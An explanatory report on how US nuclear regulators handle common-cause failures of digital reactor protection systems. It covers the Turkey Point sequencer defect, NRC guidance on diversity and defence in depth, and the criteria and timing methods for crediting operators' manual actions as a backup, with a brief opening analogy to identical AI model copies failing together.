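# Manual operator actions as the backup when digital safety systems fail together

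## Why redundant digital protection can fail all at once

A nuclear power plant's protection system automatically shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when something goes wrong. In newer and modernised plants this system is often digital, with several copies so that the reactor is still protected if one breaks down. But the copies usually run the same software, so one hidden defect could disable all of them at once. Regulators let plants address part of this risk by relying on operators, who would notice that the automatic system had not acted and start the protective equipment by hand, using controls that the defect cannot affect. Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on whether operators can do this reliably in the time they would have. A similar question arises wherever many copies of one AI model could go wrong in the same way at the same time.

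### Four copies of the same equipment

When a protection system detects dangerous conditions, it first trips the reactor by dropping control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which would overheat and melt without cooling, so the system also starts emergency cooling pumps. To keep radioactive material inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, it closes valves on the pipes that run through it.

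A typical design has four divisions, each with its own sensors, computers and power supply, and the reactor trips when any two of the four signal a trip. This is called redundancy, because several units do the same job and the system still works if one fails. As an invented example, suppose each division fails to respond once in a thousand demands and the failures are independent. The reactor then fails to trip only if at least three divisions fail on the same demand, which happens about four times in a billion demands.

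Suppose the software in every division contains a plausibility check. A broken sensor can give readings that jump about, so the check discards any reading that changes faster than a set limit and keeps the last good value. The programmer set the limit a little too low. The error has no effect for years, because the pressure in the reactor never changes that fast. Then a large pipe breaks, the pressure plunges, and the software in the first division discards the true readings. The other three divisions do the same, since they run the same program and their sensors measure the same falling pressure. All four computers hold the normal value from a moment before the break, so none trips the reactor.

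If one demand in ten thousand comes from a break this fast, the reactor will fail to trip at least once in ten thousand demands, 25,000 times the earlier figure. Adding a fifth division that runs the same program would not help.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which NRC staff use to review digital systems, defines the term as the failure of several systems, usually identical ones, through a shared cause. Here, that cause is a hidden design defect in hardware or software. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), a report for the NRC also known as NUREG/CR-6303, sets out the standard method for finding such weak points. Preckshot wrote that redundancy deals adequately with random, independent faults but leaves non-random ones, for which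 multiplying each unit's probability of failure does not give the probability that the system will fail.

In 1969, before plants used digital safety equipment, the NRC's predecessor was already asking reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could disable redundant equipment together. With analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume that a shared failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion or wear, which maintenance staff had a chance to catch. Software does not wear out, but a defect in it is fully present from the first day and stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. Digital systems also combine functions that older plants kept in separate cabinets, as Dorman, then the NRC's executive director for operations, pointed out to the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022).

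### The sequencers at Turkey Point

A failure similar to the invented example happened at Turkey Point, a plant with two reactors in Florida. It had four sequencers, small industrial computers that start the emergency pumps and fans one after another. On 3 November 1994, during a test, one of them failed to start a pump. The utility traced the failure to a software defect in all four, which it described in its report to the NRC, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995).

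The defect was in the self-test, a feature meant to make the equipment more dependable. Each sequencer ran through a sixteen-hour cycle of simulated emergencies, during which an inhibit signal could block the start commands. A real emergency signal should have ended the test and lifted the inhibit. In five of the hourly steps, the real signal ended the test but kept the inhibit on. With the self-test running, each sequencer therefore could not be relied on to send start commands for about five hours in every sixteen, although the defect did no harm in accidents that also cut off outside power.

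The utility estimated that all four would have been unfit together about a third of the time if their test cycles ran in step. If the cycles were unrelated, simple multiplication gives about one percent. Every copy had the same defect in both cases, so the difference came from whether the trigger reached all the copies at once. The later review found a second error that could stop a containment spray pump from starting, but only if a pressure signal arrived within a particular window of about 60 milliseconds. In past tests the start times of the two spray pumps had differed by 90 to 500 milliseconds, so the utility thought it very unlikely that both would hit the window. A defect triggered by a pipe break itself would have no such protection, because every division measures the break.

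Both the logic designer and the independent verifier missed the defect, and the testers had not tried real emergency signals during every step of the self-test. Earlier in 1994, another pump had failed to start during a false alarm, and engineers attributed this to an intermittent fault that they could not reproduce. Once they knew about the defect, they could reproduce the failure at will. NRC inspectors called the inadequate review and testing of the 1991 design change an apparent violation, and found that the utility had responded too narrowly to a notice about a sequencer test problem at another plant. No accident requiring the sequencers occurred while the defect was present.

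### Failure to start, and false starts

Turkey Point's defect kept equipment from starting when it should. A common-cause failure can also start equipment or open a valve when nothing is wrong, which engineers call spurious actuation. The NRC has analysts assume that a function is lost at the worst moment, during an accident or disturbance that needs it, but treat a spurious actuation as the start of a separate event, with no other accident under way.

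Operators can normally detect a false start because instruments on the pump or valve show that it has moved, so it is often the milder failure. However, the NRC warns that a partial start can be worse than none. If one division of emergency cooling starts while the displays wrongly indicate that the whole system has started, an operator may need longer to work out what is wrong than if no start signal had been sent. This is the more serious case for a plant that relies on operators as the backup, because the same defect impairs both the equipment and the information they would act on.

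### Why testing does not settle the matter

The NRC accepts testing for software defects as grounds for setting aside a common-cause failure only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic, and every transition between operating modes.

A device with fifty on/off inputs has about 1.1 quadrillion input combinations. Trying each one once, at a million tests a second, would take about 36 years, and that doesn't include testing different sequences of inputs. Real systems are harder to test because they also take in continuous measurements and exchange data over networks. The NRC concludes that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail. Good development and testing remove many defects but cannot show that none are left.

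### Layers of defence and diversity

If engineers cannot rule the defect out, they can ask what would still protect the plant if it caused a failure. Under the old principle of defence in depth, several successive barriers must all fail before anyone is harmed. Preckshot distinguished four such layers in a plant's instruments and controls. Ordinary control equipment keeps the reactor within its normal range. If that fails, the reactor trip shuts down the chain reaction. If the trip fails as well, the emergency systems keep cooling the fuel, which gives operators time to find another way to shut the reactor down. The last layer is the displays and manual controls that operators use. It is the slowest layer but also the most flexible, because people can reason about a situation that no designer foresaw.

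Layers of protection help only if one defect cannot disable several of them, and the reactor trip and emergency systems may well run on the same type of computer. The remedy is diversity, which means doing a job in two ways different enough that one defect is unlikely to disable both. Preckshot divided diversity into six kinds, each with its own weakness.

| Kind of diversity | What differs | Weak spot |
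|---|---|---|
| Design | The technology or approach, such as analogue circuits beside a digital computer | Different designs may still share elements |
| Equipment | The manufacturer, processor or circuit boards | Two suppliers may sell the same board under different labels |
| Functional | The physical action, such as inserting rods or injecting boron | Reversing the trip logic, so that power on rather than power off means "trip", helps less than engineers once thought |
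| Human | The companies, managers, designers and testers | A firm new to nuclear work may make basic errors |
| Signal | The quantity measured, such as pressure or neutron flux | Different quantities may depend on the same type of sensor |
| Software | The algorithms, logic, timing and operating system | Programmers working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes |

"Human" in this list refers to the people who design and maintain the equipment, not operators acting as a backup. Preckshot called the data behind the last row "very sparse". He also insisted that diversity is no substitute for independence, since even two quite different devices lose power together if they share a power supply that fails.

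A defence-in-depth and diversity assessment applies these ideas. In Preckshot's method, the analyst divides the system into blocks, each the smallest piece of equipment whose internal failures will not spread to the rest, and decides which blocks are alike enough to share a defect. The analyst then assumes that one block fails in all four divisions at once and that its outputs take the worst credible values. All other equipment is assumed to work correctly but to respond to any false signals it receives. The analyst works out the consequences for every disturbance and accident in the plant's safety analysis, checks whether the remaining layers keep the plant within its limits, and moves on to the next block.

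The method's great advantage is that it does not require guessing which bug is present. Preckshot thought that listing every software error was impossible on any human time scale, and unnecessary because many different errors produce the same wrong output. The method also relies little on the computer's own checks, because it assumes that self-diagnosis finds only the malfunctions its designers anticipated.

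One of his worked examples, for a pressurised water reactor, shows how a digital failure can also disable the human backup. Failure of one set of computers stopped every automatic trip but left the manual trip working. Failure of another set, the logic controllers further down the line, stopped both automatic and manual starts of all the emergency equipment. The operators' switches fed into those same controllers, so even a crew that diagnosed the failure correctly could not have started the equipment.

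For this reason the NRC's four-point policy on digital common-cause failure includes displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital system. They must serve the plant's critical safety functions, the ones that prevent a direct and immediate threat to the public. For the light-water reactors in use today, Dorman listed five:

- control of the nuclear reaction
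- removal of heat from the core
- keeping enough coolant in the reactor
- isolation of the containment
- keeping the containment intact

Other types of reactor may have a different list.

### Too unlikely to design for, too uncertain to count

A plant's design basis is the set of events that it must withstand under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It includes random failures of single components, because these will probably happen during the plant's life. Since 1993 the NRC has classed digital common-cause failures as "beyond design basis", meaning it judged them possible but too unlikely to require that the plant's design fully account for them.

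However, the NRC also holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, and Dorman wrote that experience so far is insufficient for confident estimates. The label therefore rests on a judgement that the failures are rare, without a measured frequency to support it. Analysts can estimate the risk from a defect once somebody has found it. The Turkey Point utility estimated that its sequencers had raised the yearly chance of core damage by about two in a million, or 3.2 percent, assuming that operators would step in. Analysts cannot make such an estimate for a defect that nobody has found, so Dorman's approach was to assume a cautiously high probability of failure and see how much the plant's risk would rise.

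For events beyond the design basis, the applicant may use best-estimate methods, which start from realistic values of power, temperature, pressure and flow and assume that equipment unaffected by the failure will work. The analyst assumes only one accident at a time. In a rare accident, the release of radiation must still stay within the dose guidelines, and the reactor's coolant boundary and containment must remain intact. In a more common disturbance, the release must stay within a tenth of those guidelines, and the coolant boundary must remain intact.

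Under realistic assumptions, the calculated heat-up of the plant is usually slower, which leaves more time for a slow backup. Turkey Point illustrates how much the calculation can matter. Studies from 1988 of a generic Westinghouse reactor found that, after the largest pipe break, emergency injection could be delayed by about one minute before the fuel cladding exceeded its temperature limit. After the defect came to light, a new Westinghouse calculation supported a limit of four minutes. The two calculations may differ in more than realism, but a backup that is far too slow for a one-minute limit could be adequate for a four-minute limit.

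### An existing system, a new one, or a person

When an assessment finds that a common-cause failure would leave a gap in protection, the plant can fill it with one of three kinds of diverse means that the NRC recognises. The first is a suitable system the plant already has. Many reactors have separate equipment for when a disturbance occurs and the normal trip fails, and this can count as the backup if the defect cannot affect it and it responds to the same events. The second is a new automatic system, usually called a diverse actuation system, which adds cost and complexity.

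The third possibility is an operator. The controls must connect to the plant downstream of anything the defect could disable, and the applicant must show that the action is feasible and reliable in the time the accident allows. Within two days of the discovery at Turkey Point, trainers there had run six control room crews through the largest pipe break in a simulator, with the sequencers of one reactor failed. *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* reports that the crews took between 1 minute 30 seconds and 3 minutes 15 seconds to start all the available emergency equipment, though injection itself may have begun somewhat sooner. All six times exceeded the one-minute limit but were within the four-minute limit, the slowest by 45 seconds.

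## When regulators accept a person as the backup

The Turkey Point crews were working in a simulator, just after the plant had learned of the defect. Before a US plant can rely on a manual action in its safety analysis, it must show the NRC that operators would act reliably in a real emergency and that a defect that disables the digital safety system could not also disable their switches and displays. The NRC developed these conditions over more than four decades, and the industry has disputed several of them.

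### From separate layers to a human backup

The NRC's 1971 general design criteria for reactors still list the simultaneous failure of redundant equipment as something designers must consider, although the criteria do not fully cover it. One criterion requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" to preserve the plant's protection function. It concerns equipment and does not mention operators.

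In 1979 the NRC published NUREG-0493, an assessment of a proposed reactor design called RESAR-414 with a digital computer protection system. The defence against a shared software failure was a specified degree of separation between the layers of protection, so that a failure in one would not spread to the next. The NRC's staff recounted this history in a 2020 draft, which an outside engineer annotated and returned to them as *Comments on BTP 7-19 Revision 8 Draft* (Scarola, 2020). By 1991, the staff were warning the Commission, the appointed body that heads the agency, about common-cause failures in digital systems for a new generation of reactors.

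The Commission set its policy in July 1993. Applicants had to carry out a defence-in-depth and diversity assessment, provide a diverse means of protection where the assessment showed a need, and equip the control room with displays and manual controls that the failure could not affect.

The staff had wanted to specify these displays and controls in detail and to require that the controls be hardwired, meaning that each has its own wires instead of sending commands through a computer network. The Commission accepted such details only as general guidance, to apply where practical. Today the NRC does not require the displays and controls to be hardwired or to meet the standards for safety-grade equipment.

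The staff turned the policy into review instructions, Branch Technical Position 7-19, and have revised them repeatedly. In 2018 they planned to match the depth of the analysis to the importance of the system. A reactor trip system needs a full assessment, but the chiller that cools the control room needs less because plant staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if those fail. Revision 8 followed in January 2021.

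Dorman's 2022 proposal went further by asking the Commission to let applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection a digital failure requires, with the option of having no diverse automatic backup. The Commission approved an edited version in May 2023 and applied it to every type of licence application. The staff put it into effect with Revision 9 in May 2024.

Revision 9 is guidance for NRC reviewers and does not bind applicants. An applicant that departs from it must identify the differences and explain how its alternative complies with the regulations.

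### What the 2023 policy asks for

The policy has four points. Under point 1, the applicant assesses the plant's defence in depth and diversity in as much detail as the risk warrants. Under point 2, the applicant analyses each possible common-cause failure, using realistic calculations, risk estimates or both. Points 3 and 4 determine what operators may do and what equipment they must have.

Under Point 3, the applicant can show that the design reasonably prevents a failure, that something else in the plant makes up for it, or that the failure adds too little risk to matter. If the failure matters and no other measure is good enough, the plant must have a diverse means of protection. The NRC accepts either automatic or manual actuation, provided it comes "within an acceptable timeframe". The backup may do the same job as the failed system or a different job that also protects the plant.

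The NRC sets no fixed time limit for manual actions. The limit comes from the analysis of each accident, which is why the recalculation at Turkey Point mattered.

To decide whether a failure adds too little risk to matter, the analyst usually assumes it is certain to happen and calculates how much the plant's overall risk rises. The analyst may use a probability below one if it is cautious and the applicant can justify it. The added risk is small enough if the failure raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million and the yearly chance of a large early release of radiation by less than one in ten million. Ordinary good design and testing are then enough. By the utility's estimate, the sequencer defect at Turkey Point would have failed this test.

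An applicant can also propose a technical measure other than diversity. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer, a device that does not depend on the main software and puts equipment into its safe state if the software stops responding. The timer would detect a frozen computer, but not the fault in the earlier invented example, where all four computers kept running normally while holding an old pressure reading.

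Point 4, the requirement for independent displays and manual controls in the control room, applies even if an automatic system satisfies point 3. The controls must work at the level of a whole system or division. For example, one switch might start a division's pumps and open its valves together, so that an operator with a few minutes to act does not have to operate each one separately. A plant may use these controls for the manual action it relies on under point 3, and the NRC expects most manual controls accepted under point 3 to satisfy point 4 too.

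The policy also lets an applicant propose a different approach to point 4 if the plant would be as safe. This gives designers some freedom over where the equipment goes and how much of it the control room needs. Other conditions generally still apply wherever the equipment is:

- The actions must be feasible and reliable.
- Operators must have written procedures and training for them.
- The equipment must be good enough for the conditions of the accident.
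- The failure must be unlikely to affect that equipment.

### Four tests for a manual action

Under point 3, the NRC tells its reviewers to accept a manual action if it meets four criteria:

1. The applicant has validated the action as feasible and reliable through a human-factors process, and has related what the operators must do to the plant's safety criteria.
2. The equipment that the operators use is unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure as the equipment that does the job in the digital system.
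3. Operators can reach the equipment during the accident, and it is of adequate quality and will work in those conditions.
4. The displays and controls can do what is needed to keep the plant within its operating limits.

A manual action must be both feasible and reliable. It is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available during the accident, and reliable if crews can be expected to complete it whenever it is needed, even if they are tired or first suspected a different fault. One fast run in a simulator is evidence of feasibility but only weak evidence of reliability. NRC reviewers look for a staged process of analysis and testing, which they can make more or less demanding depending on the risk.

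The criterion on access matters most for actions outside the control room. A hand-operated valve in a distant corridor may be immune to software defects, but it is useless if steam or radiation keeps the operator from reaching it. The applicant has to show that such equipment would be reliable, available and accessible in the accident for which the plant needs it.

The backup equipment does not have to meet the full standards for safety equipment. However, older engineering standards in many plants' licences require certain manual controls to be as good as the protection system, and the 2023 policy does not remove that requirement.

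The NRC asks reactor engineers, instrument engineers and human-factors specialists to review an application together, because no single specialist can judge all four criteria. Reactor engineers check how long the plant can go without operator action, instrument engineers check whether the controls are separate, and human-factors specialists check whether operators can do the job.

### Why the switch must connect downstream

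The signal to start a pump passes through a chain of equipment. Sensors measure the pressure, computers check whether it is too low, and further logic combines the results from the four divisions. A controller then sends the command to the switchgear that powers the pump. The control room's "start" button may feed into the computers near the beginning of this chain. If a defect disables those computers or the controller after them, pressing the button does not start the pump, as in Preckshot's worked example.

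The NRC therefore says that a backup control should connect downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect. In this example, the wire from the backup switch would join the chain after the controller, close to the pump. The backup display also needs a path from the sensor that bypasses the computers that could fail. If the failed computers process its readings, operators may see a normal pressure and have no reason to use the switch.

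A plant can therefore have two sets of manual controls in one room, and only the backup set has to survive the failure. The 2020 draft seemed to require more, because it described the operators' displays and controls as a layer that shares no cause of failure with the other three layers. Nuclear Automation Engineering (2020), Scarola's firm, replied that no regulation requires the protection system's own displays and manual controls to be independent of its automatic functions. The firm thought a separate backup set was enough and that the extra independence would add cost for no benefit.

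A failed system can override a manual switch even when the switch is in the right place. The main system and the backup often send commands to the same pump through a shared priority module, which determines which command takes effect. The draft said that the main system should have priority as long as it was operable and available. The firm called this technically incorrect. A system that has failed because of a hidden defect can still appear to be available while it tells the pump to stay off. If the main system had priority, that command would override an operator trying to start the pump.

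The firm's answer was to give priority to the safe action, whichever system commands it. Revision 9 is closer to that view. Under it, reviewers should make sure that safety and protection functions always come first when systems share equipment. The NRC notes, however, that some components have more than one safe state. A valve that supplies water to a steam generator, for instance, may need to open to cool the reactor, but to close if that generator has broken. A fixed rule that always gives priority to opening the valve would be wrong in some accidents, so the designer has to work out the priorities for each component.

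### Time to notice and time to act

The same draft had a weak test for timing. It accepted a manual action if there was "sufficient time available for the operators to determine the need for manual operator action". Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that recognising the need is only the first step. Suppose a pump must start within ten minutes, and the crew needs six minutes to realise that the automatic system has failed and another five to start the pump. The action passes the draft's test because the crew recognises the need with four minutes left, but the pump starts a minute too late. The firm wanted a margin between the time available and the time needed for the whole action, as the NRC's own human-factors guidance already required.

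The draft required the backup to differ from the automatic safety system. The firm argued that it must also differ from the manual controls operators normally use in some accidents, since one defect could disable both. Its example was the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam side of the plant. Operators have to identify the damaged generator and isolate it, and in a modern, highly integrated plant, the controls for this may run on the same digital equipment as the automatic protection.

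The NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* does not address these two objections. It covers letters about an earlier draft, from January 2020, and the firm raised the objections in May, before a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Commission. The wording has since changed. In Revision 9, the test is whether operators perform the action in time to mitigate the event effectively, which covers execution as well as recognition. The backup must now be diverse from any equipment that performs the same function within the digital system, and that equipment can include manual controls.

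The question of existing manual actions came up again when the staff drafted Revision 9. They had proposed that any estimate of risk should account for how a digital failure affects the operators' ability to act. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, wanted to limit this to actions intended to compensate for the failure. The staff refused in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, because that limit could overlook other effects of the failure, and held that the analysis must consider every operator action the failure affects. This meets much of the firm's concern, at least for applicants who use the risk-based method. Those who use realistic accident calculations instead must still examine each accident in the plant's safety analysis, so a careful assessment of a tube rupture should reveal the problem too.

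### Acting before the pipe breaks

A sudden break in a large pipe is the hardest case for a human backup because it leaves operators the least time to act. The NEI argued that large pipes usually leak before they break, so operators can shut the reactor down before a large break if the plant can detect a small leak and has procedures for responding to it. The NRC had accepted this reasoning in Revision 4 of its guidance and in some licensing decisions. In its comments on Revision 8, the NEI asked the NRC to explicitly allow this approach in place of a deeper human-factors evaluation or a diverse automatic system.

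The proposal has some merit. An instantaneous, complete break is a deliberately severe assumption, and the rules for common-cause failures allow realistic ones. If a pipe leaks first, the crew has much longer than a few minutes to act. But the argument depends on the pipe leaking before it breaks, the detector working, and operators taking a small leak seriously enough to shut down a plant that is otherwise running well. The NEI's version would have dropped the closer study of the operators' response.

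The staff agreed that leak detection could help but declined to approve it for all plants. They explained in their analysis of the comments that whether it works depends on features of each site, and that an applicant that relies on operators to prevent an accident should still evaluate how well they would perform. Revision 9 lets reviewers consider such a case individually, looking at the pipe design, how cracks would grow, the leak detectors' capabilities and the operators' procedures.

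Nuclear Automation Engineering also asked that the leak detectors, and the controls operators would use in response, be immune to the failure in the protection system. Otherwise, the same defect could hide the leak and then block the response to the break. It asked that the detectors and controls be of higher quality than ordinary plant equipment unless they are in continuous use, and that the plant have rules for keeping them in working order.

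The NEI raised the subject again in 2023, asking the NRC to list a realistic break-opening time, instead of an instantaneous break, among its examples of acceptable assumptions. The change could have made a large difference to operators, since a slower break would give them more time. The NRC replied that methods for realistic accident calculations belonged in other guidance.

### How much of the plant the rule covers

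The NEI also asked the staff to limit Revision 8 of the guidance to software failures. The staff kept hardware design defects in, because a hidden error in a circuit can disable every copy, just as a programming error can.

The NEI, the only commenter on Revision 9, asked the NRC to limit the scope to important safety systems, such as those that trip the reactor and start the emergency equipment. It argued that the existing boundaries were unclear and that the NRC's categories of importance conflicted with other industry practice. The NRC agreed that its terms were inconsistent and revised them, but it kept the wider scope because the Commission's policy refers to digital instrumentation and control systems in general.

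The wider scope matters for human backup because operators depend on much equipment that does not itself protect the reactor. The NRC gives the example of a plant that replaces its control-room alarms with digital ones. If the new alarms all fail, every automatic protective function still works, but operators may not realize they need to act. The analyst can either assume that the operators will fail or recalculate their chance of failure using evidence that other instruments would alert them. An assessment confined to the trip and emergency systems could leave this weakness out.

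The two sides also disagreed about what probability of digital failure to assume. The NEI expected the industry to start by treating the failure as certain, but did not want that written into the acceptance criteria. It argued that combining this assumption with other cautious ones, such as those in fire studies, could distort the results. It asked for permission to use justified best estimates instead. The staff refused, keeping to the position in Dorman's paper, though they may consider such estimates if better data appear. In practice, a plant therefore cannot easily avoid providing a backup by arguing that its software is very unlikely to fail.

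The industry got more of what it wanted on the location of equipment. The draft of Revision 9 said a backup outside the control room could not satisfy point 4. The NEI pointed out that the Commission had expressly allowed other approaches, and that a human-factors analysis might show another location was acceptable. The staff said they disagreed with the comment, but the final version leaves out the sentence and lets an applicant justify a different arrangement.

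The industry also won an exemption from enhanced quality standards for ordinary control systems that serve as backups and run all the time, such as the one that regulates the water level in the steam generators. Staff will soon notice if these systems fail, but a system that normally stands idle needs evidence that it would work when needed. Nuclear Automation Engineering similarly argued that operators would discover a fault in any manual control they use often. By the same reasoning, a special backup switch that nobody normally uses needs regular testing.

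### Foreign experience

Thomas Gurdziel, a member of the public, asked why every reference in the draft of Revision 8 came from the United States. He wanted the NRC to draw on regulators in France, China, South Korea, Russia and Canada, and said he understood that France was already on its fourth generation of digital equipment.

The staff replied in the NRC's comment analysis that they had taken international experience into account. One report they cite, on diversity strategies, draws on standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The latter has a standard specifically on coping with common-cause failure in nuclear instrumentation. The staff had also worked with foreign regulators, including those of the five countries Gurdziel named, on documents such as a 2013 common position on software failures in digital safety systems. They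 considered their guidance consistent with that position.

That consistency applies to how software failures are treated in general. The staff's reply does not compare how long different countries expect a plant to protect itself before operators must act, or what evidence each country requires to show that operators can do so. The US criteria are based mainly on American engineering standards that the NRC has written into its regulations.

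## How a manual action is timed, tested and kept up

A plant that relies on operators as a backup has to show that the time required for their action is shorter than the time available, with some margin, and that crews will still be fast enough years later. The time available comes from the accident analysis and runs from the start of the accident until the action would come too late. The time required is how long a crew needs to notice the problem, work out what is wrong, find the right procedure and act.

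An attachment to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), another chapter of the agency's guidance for its reviewers, gives a four-phase method for showing this. The plant first estimates both times, and people who did not make the estimates then check them. Next, crews perform the action in a full simulator, and afterward the plant watches for any decline.

### The search for a standard time

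In 1978 the NRC began looking for a single rule on how quickly operators could be expected to act. The rule would also have determined which actions plants had to automate. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the staff assumed in 1982 that trained operators under high stress would fail about once in 100 attempts, and automatic controls about once in 10,000. They put the cost of new rules at $72 million and admitted that a closer analysis could shift the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without making a rule, reasoning that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and a risk study of each plant had dealt with the concern.

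The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body that writes industry standards, set minimum times for operator actions. Under *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a plant could give a task to an operator only if the accident left enough time for it. Otherwise the plant had to automate the task or redesign the system. The next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), also set minimum times, but ANS warned that they were for designing plants and not a basis for the actual times in procedures or training.

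The NRC drafted its own method for timing backup actions in 2009 and issued it more than four years later. *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) briefly describes the changes. The draft drew twelve comments, all from one industry organisation and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The staff added guidance on uncertainty in the two times. They refused to let plants rely on actions outside the control room or on actions that appear only in non-emergency procedures.

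The 2016 method replaced that version. It applies to any manual action that a safety analysis relies on, whether or not a digital failure is involved, and it includes criteria for testing actions at equipment elsewhere in the plant. The NRC set no length of time that would exempt an action from evaluation, because too many conditions can affect whether the action succeeds. In general, the sooner operators must act, the more detailed the evaluation.

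### Adding up the time required

The plant first lists, in order, everything the crew has to do. An existing plant can take the steps from its emergency procedures. A designer whose procedures are not ready can use the vendor's general guidelines or an analysis of the tasks. The plant then estimates how long each part takes.

In an invented example, the normal water supply to the steam generators fails, and a digital defect keeps the emergency pumps from starting. Engineers calculate that an operator has 30 minutes to start a pump by hand. The plant estimates that a crew would need 13:

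| Part of the response | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The first alarm appears on a panel that the defect cannot affect | 1 |
| Operators acknowledge the alarms and compare them with the backup displays | 3 |
| The supervisor selects the emergency procedure, and the crew works down to the step that checks the pumps | 5 |
| The crew sees that no pump has started and decides to start one by hand | 2 |
| An operator starts a pump with the backup switch, opens its valve and confirms that water is flowing | 2 |
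| **Total** | **13** |

Operators spend only two of the 13 minutes handling the controls. They spend most of the rest noticing, reading and deciding, and the time for these is harder to estimate. The NRC wants the plant to analyze the response in enough detail to include these mental steps, and to account for communication, travel, working conditions and anything else that slows people down or leads to mistakes.

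The estimate also has to fit the conditions of the accident. The crew may use only alarms, displays and controls that would still work. The estimate must allow time for the crew to follow every applicable procedure, even several at once. It must be based on the smallest crew the plant's licence allows, and include the time to call in more people if the action needs them. In the invented example, the people already on shift would probably have to act without outside help, since a plant's emergency support centres typically have 30 minutes to an hour to open.

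The time available and the time required must be measured from the same moment. In a 2008 white paper proposing its own method, the industry argued that plants already relied on fast manual actions, such as isolating a steam generator with a ruptured tube, typically within 30 minutes, and tripping the reactor coolant pumps within 15. Reviewers at the NRC (2008) commented, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" If a plant measures the time available from the start of the accident but the time required from the first alarm, the margin looks larger than it is. In the invented example the difference would be only one minute, but a slow leak could go unnoticed for much longer.

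*Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report* (Hunton, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of new controls for Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant whose digital upgrade the NRC (2026) has since approved. It separates two kinds of event by how easily operators can diagnose them. When a relief valve opens by mistake, operators know within seconds what has happened. When a pipe leaks inside the containment, they know something is wrong but may not know what it is or how bad it is, and they learn more only as the plant responds to their first general measures. Diagnosis time then varies between crews, so a single estimate is much less certain.

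### Where the estimates come from

The NRC accepts several sources for the time each part takes:

- interviews with operators, and surveys
- experience from operating plants
- computer models of human behaviour, which may represent a job as a network of tasks
- trials with mock-ups of the controls and displays
- panels of experts
- the ANS standard

Expert judgement is the easiest of these to obtain but the hardest to check, because experts may share a bias and the uncertainty in their figures is hard to estimate. The NRC therefore wants experts to be questioned in a structured way, and it refers plants to the methods earthquake specialists use to combine opinions on seismic hazards. Records of real events avoid this problem, but no past event matches the planned action exactly, so the plant has to set out the similarities and differences.

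The ANS standard divides an operator's response into an interval before the first indication, an interval for diagnosis, and the manipulations themselves, and gives times for each. It sets at least one minute for each "discrete manipulation", a term it did not clearly define, so the total depends heavily on how the analyst groups the controls. The industry's 2008 white paper proposed counting several controls as one manipulation if they were together on one screen. Opening two valves and starting a pump would then take one minute, but three minutes if the operator had to find each control on a different screen.

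The white paper also proposed a very short time for diagnosis. It argued that if at least two separate alarms sounded, operators would not stop to wonder whether one was false and could go to the emergency procedures almost at once. For plants with a special alarm for the digital failure, it assumed that diagnosis took no longer than a single manipulation. NRC staff found this unrealistic because an accident combined with a common-cause failure would set off a cascade of alarms and delay both detection and diagnosis. They also objected that the white paper treated any failure of the computerised displays as complete. A partial failure, like a partial start of the pumps, could take operators longer to diagnose.

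### Times from an older control room

When the staff wrote the 2016 method, they accepted the ANS standard's way of dividing up a response. But they warned that the standard's times might be inaccurate for manual actions that back up digital systems, because ANS had validated them on analogue controls.

On a conventional panel, each switch has a fixed place and the operator can reach straight for it. Starting a pump from a computer screen can involve many more steps. In the NRC's example, the operator opens the feedwater display, finds the pump, makes sure it is the right one, and checks that it is safe to start. The operator then clicks on the pump's icon, selects "on", presses "Enter", and verifies that the pump is running properly. An operator may be able to do all this within a minute, but timing the same action on a conventional panel would not establish that.

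Times from the old panels can also be too long, because operators may act faster with new controls. Hunton and colleagues considered whether Limerick's new controls could keep up with faster operators, and found no problem. To use a backup, the crew may have to turn from the screens it uses every day to a panel it rarely touches. The NRC notes that error rates could rise if a plant's safety controls are designed differently from its everyday controls. In that case, times from old analogue panels or from a working digital system would not be a safe guide to how quickly the crew could act on the backup panel.

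ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) has replaced the 1994 edition. The older standard covered safety-related operator actions and specified the times a design must provide. The new one covers time-limited manual actions connected with either design-basis events or the plant's licensing basis, and it gives methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the times. This brings it much closer to the NRC's four phases, because a plant has to test its times and keep them up to date.

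The scope of the 2019 edition does not mention digital controls, so a plant that uses a time from the standard would still need to show that the time suits its own equipment. ANS reaffirmed this edition in October 2024. The NRC's 2016 method cites the 1994 version.

### How much margin is enough

In the invented example, the crew needs 13 of the 30 minutes, which leaves a margin of 17 minutes. Whether that is enough depends on how uncertain the two times are. One approach the NRC accepts is a margin long enough for the crew to recover from any single credible error. An error is credible if operating experience and an analysis of the task make it plausible, and it may be a missed action or a wrong one.

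Suppose the operator starts the pump but forgets to open its valve. The flow meter would still read zero, and the operator would correct the mistake in two minutes. The crew might also start the wrong procedure and need six minutes to discover and correct the error. The longer recovery sets the minimum margin at six minutes. Adding this to the 13 minutes gives a total of 19, so the action passes with 11 minutes to spare.

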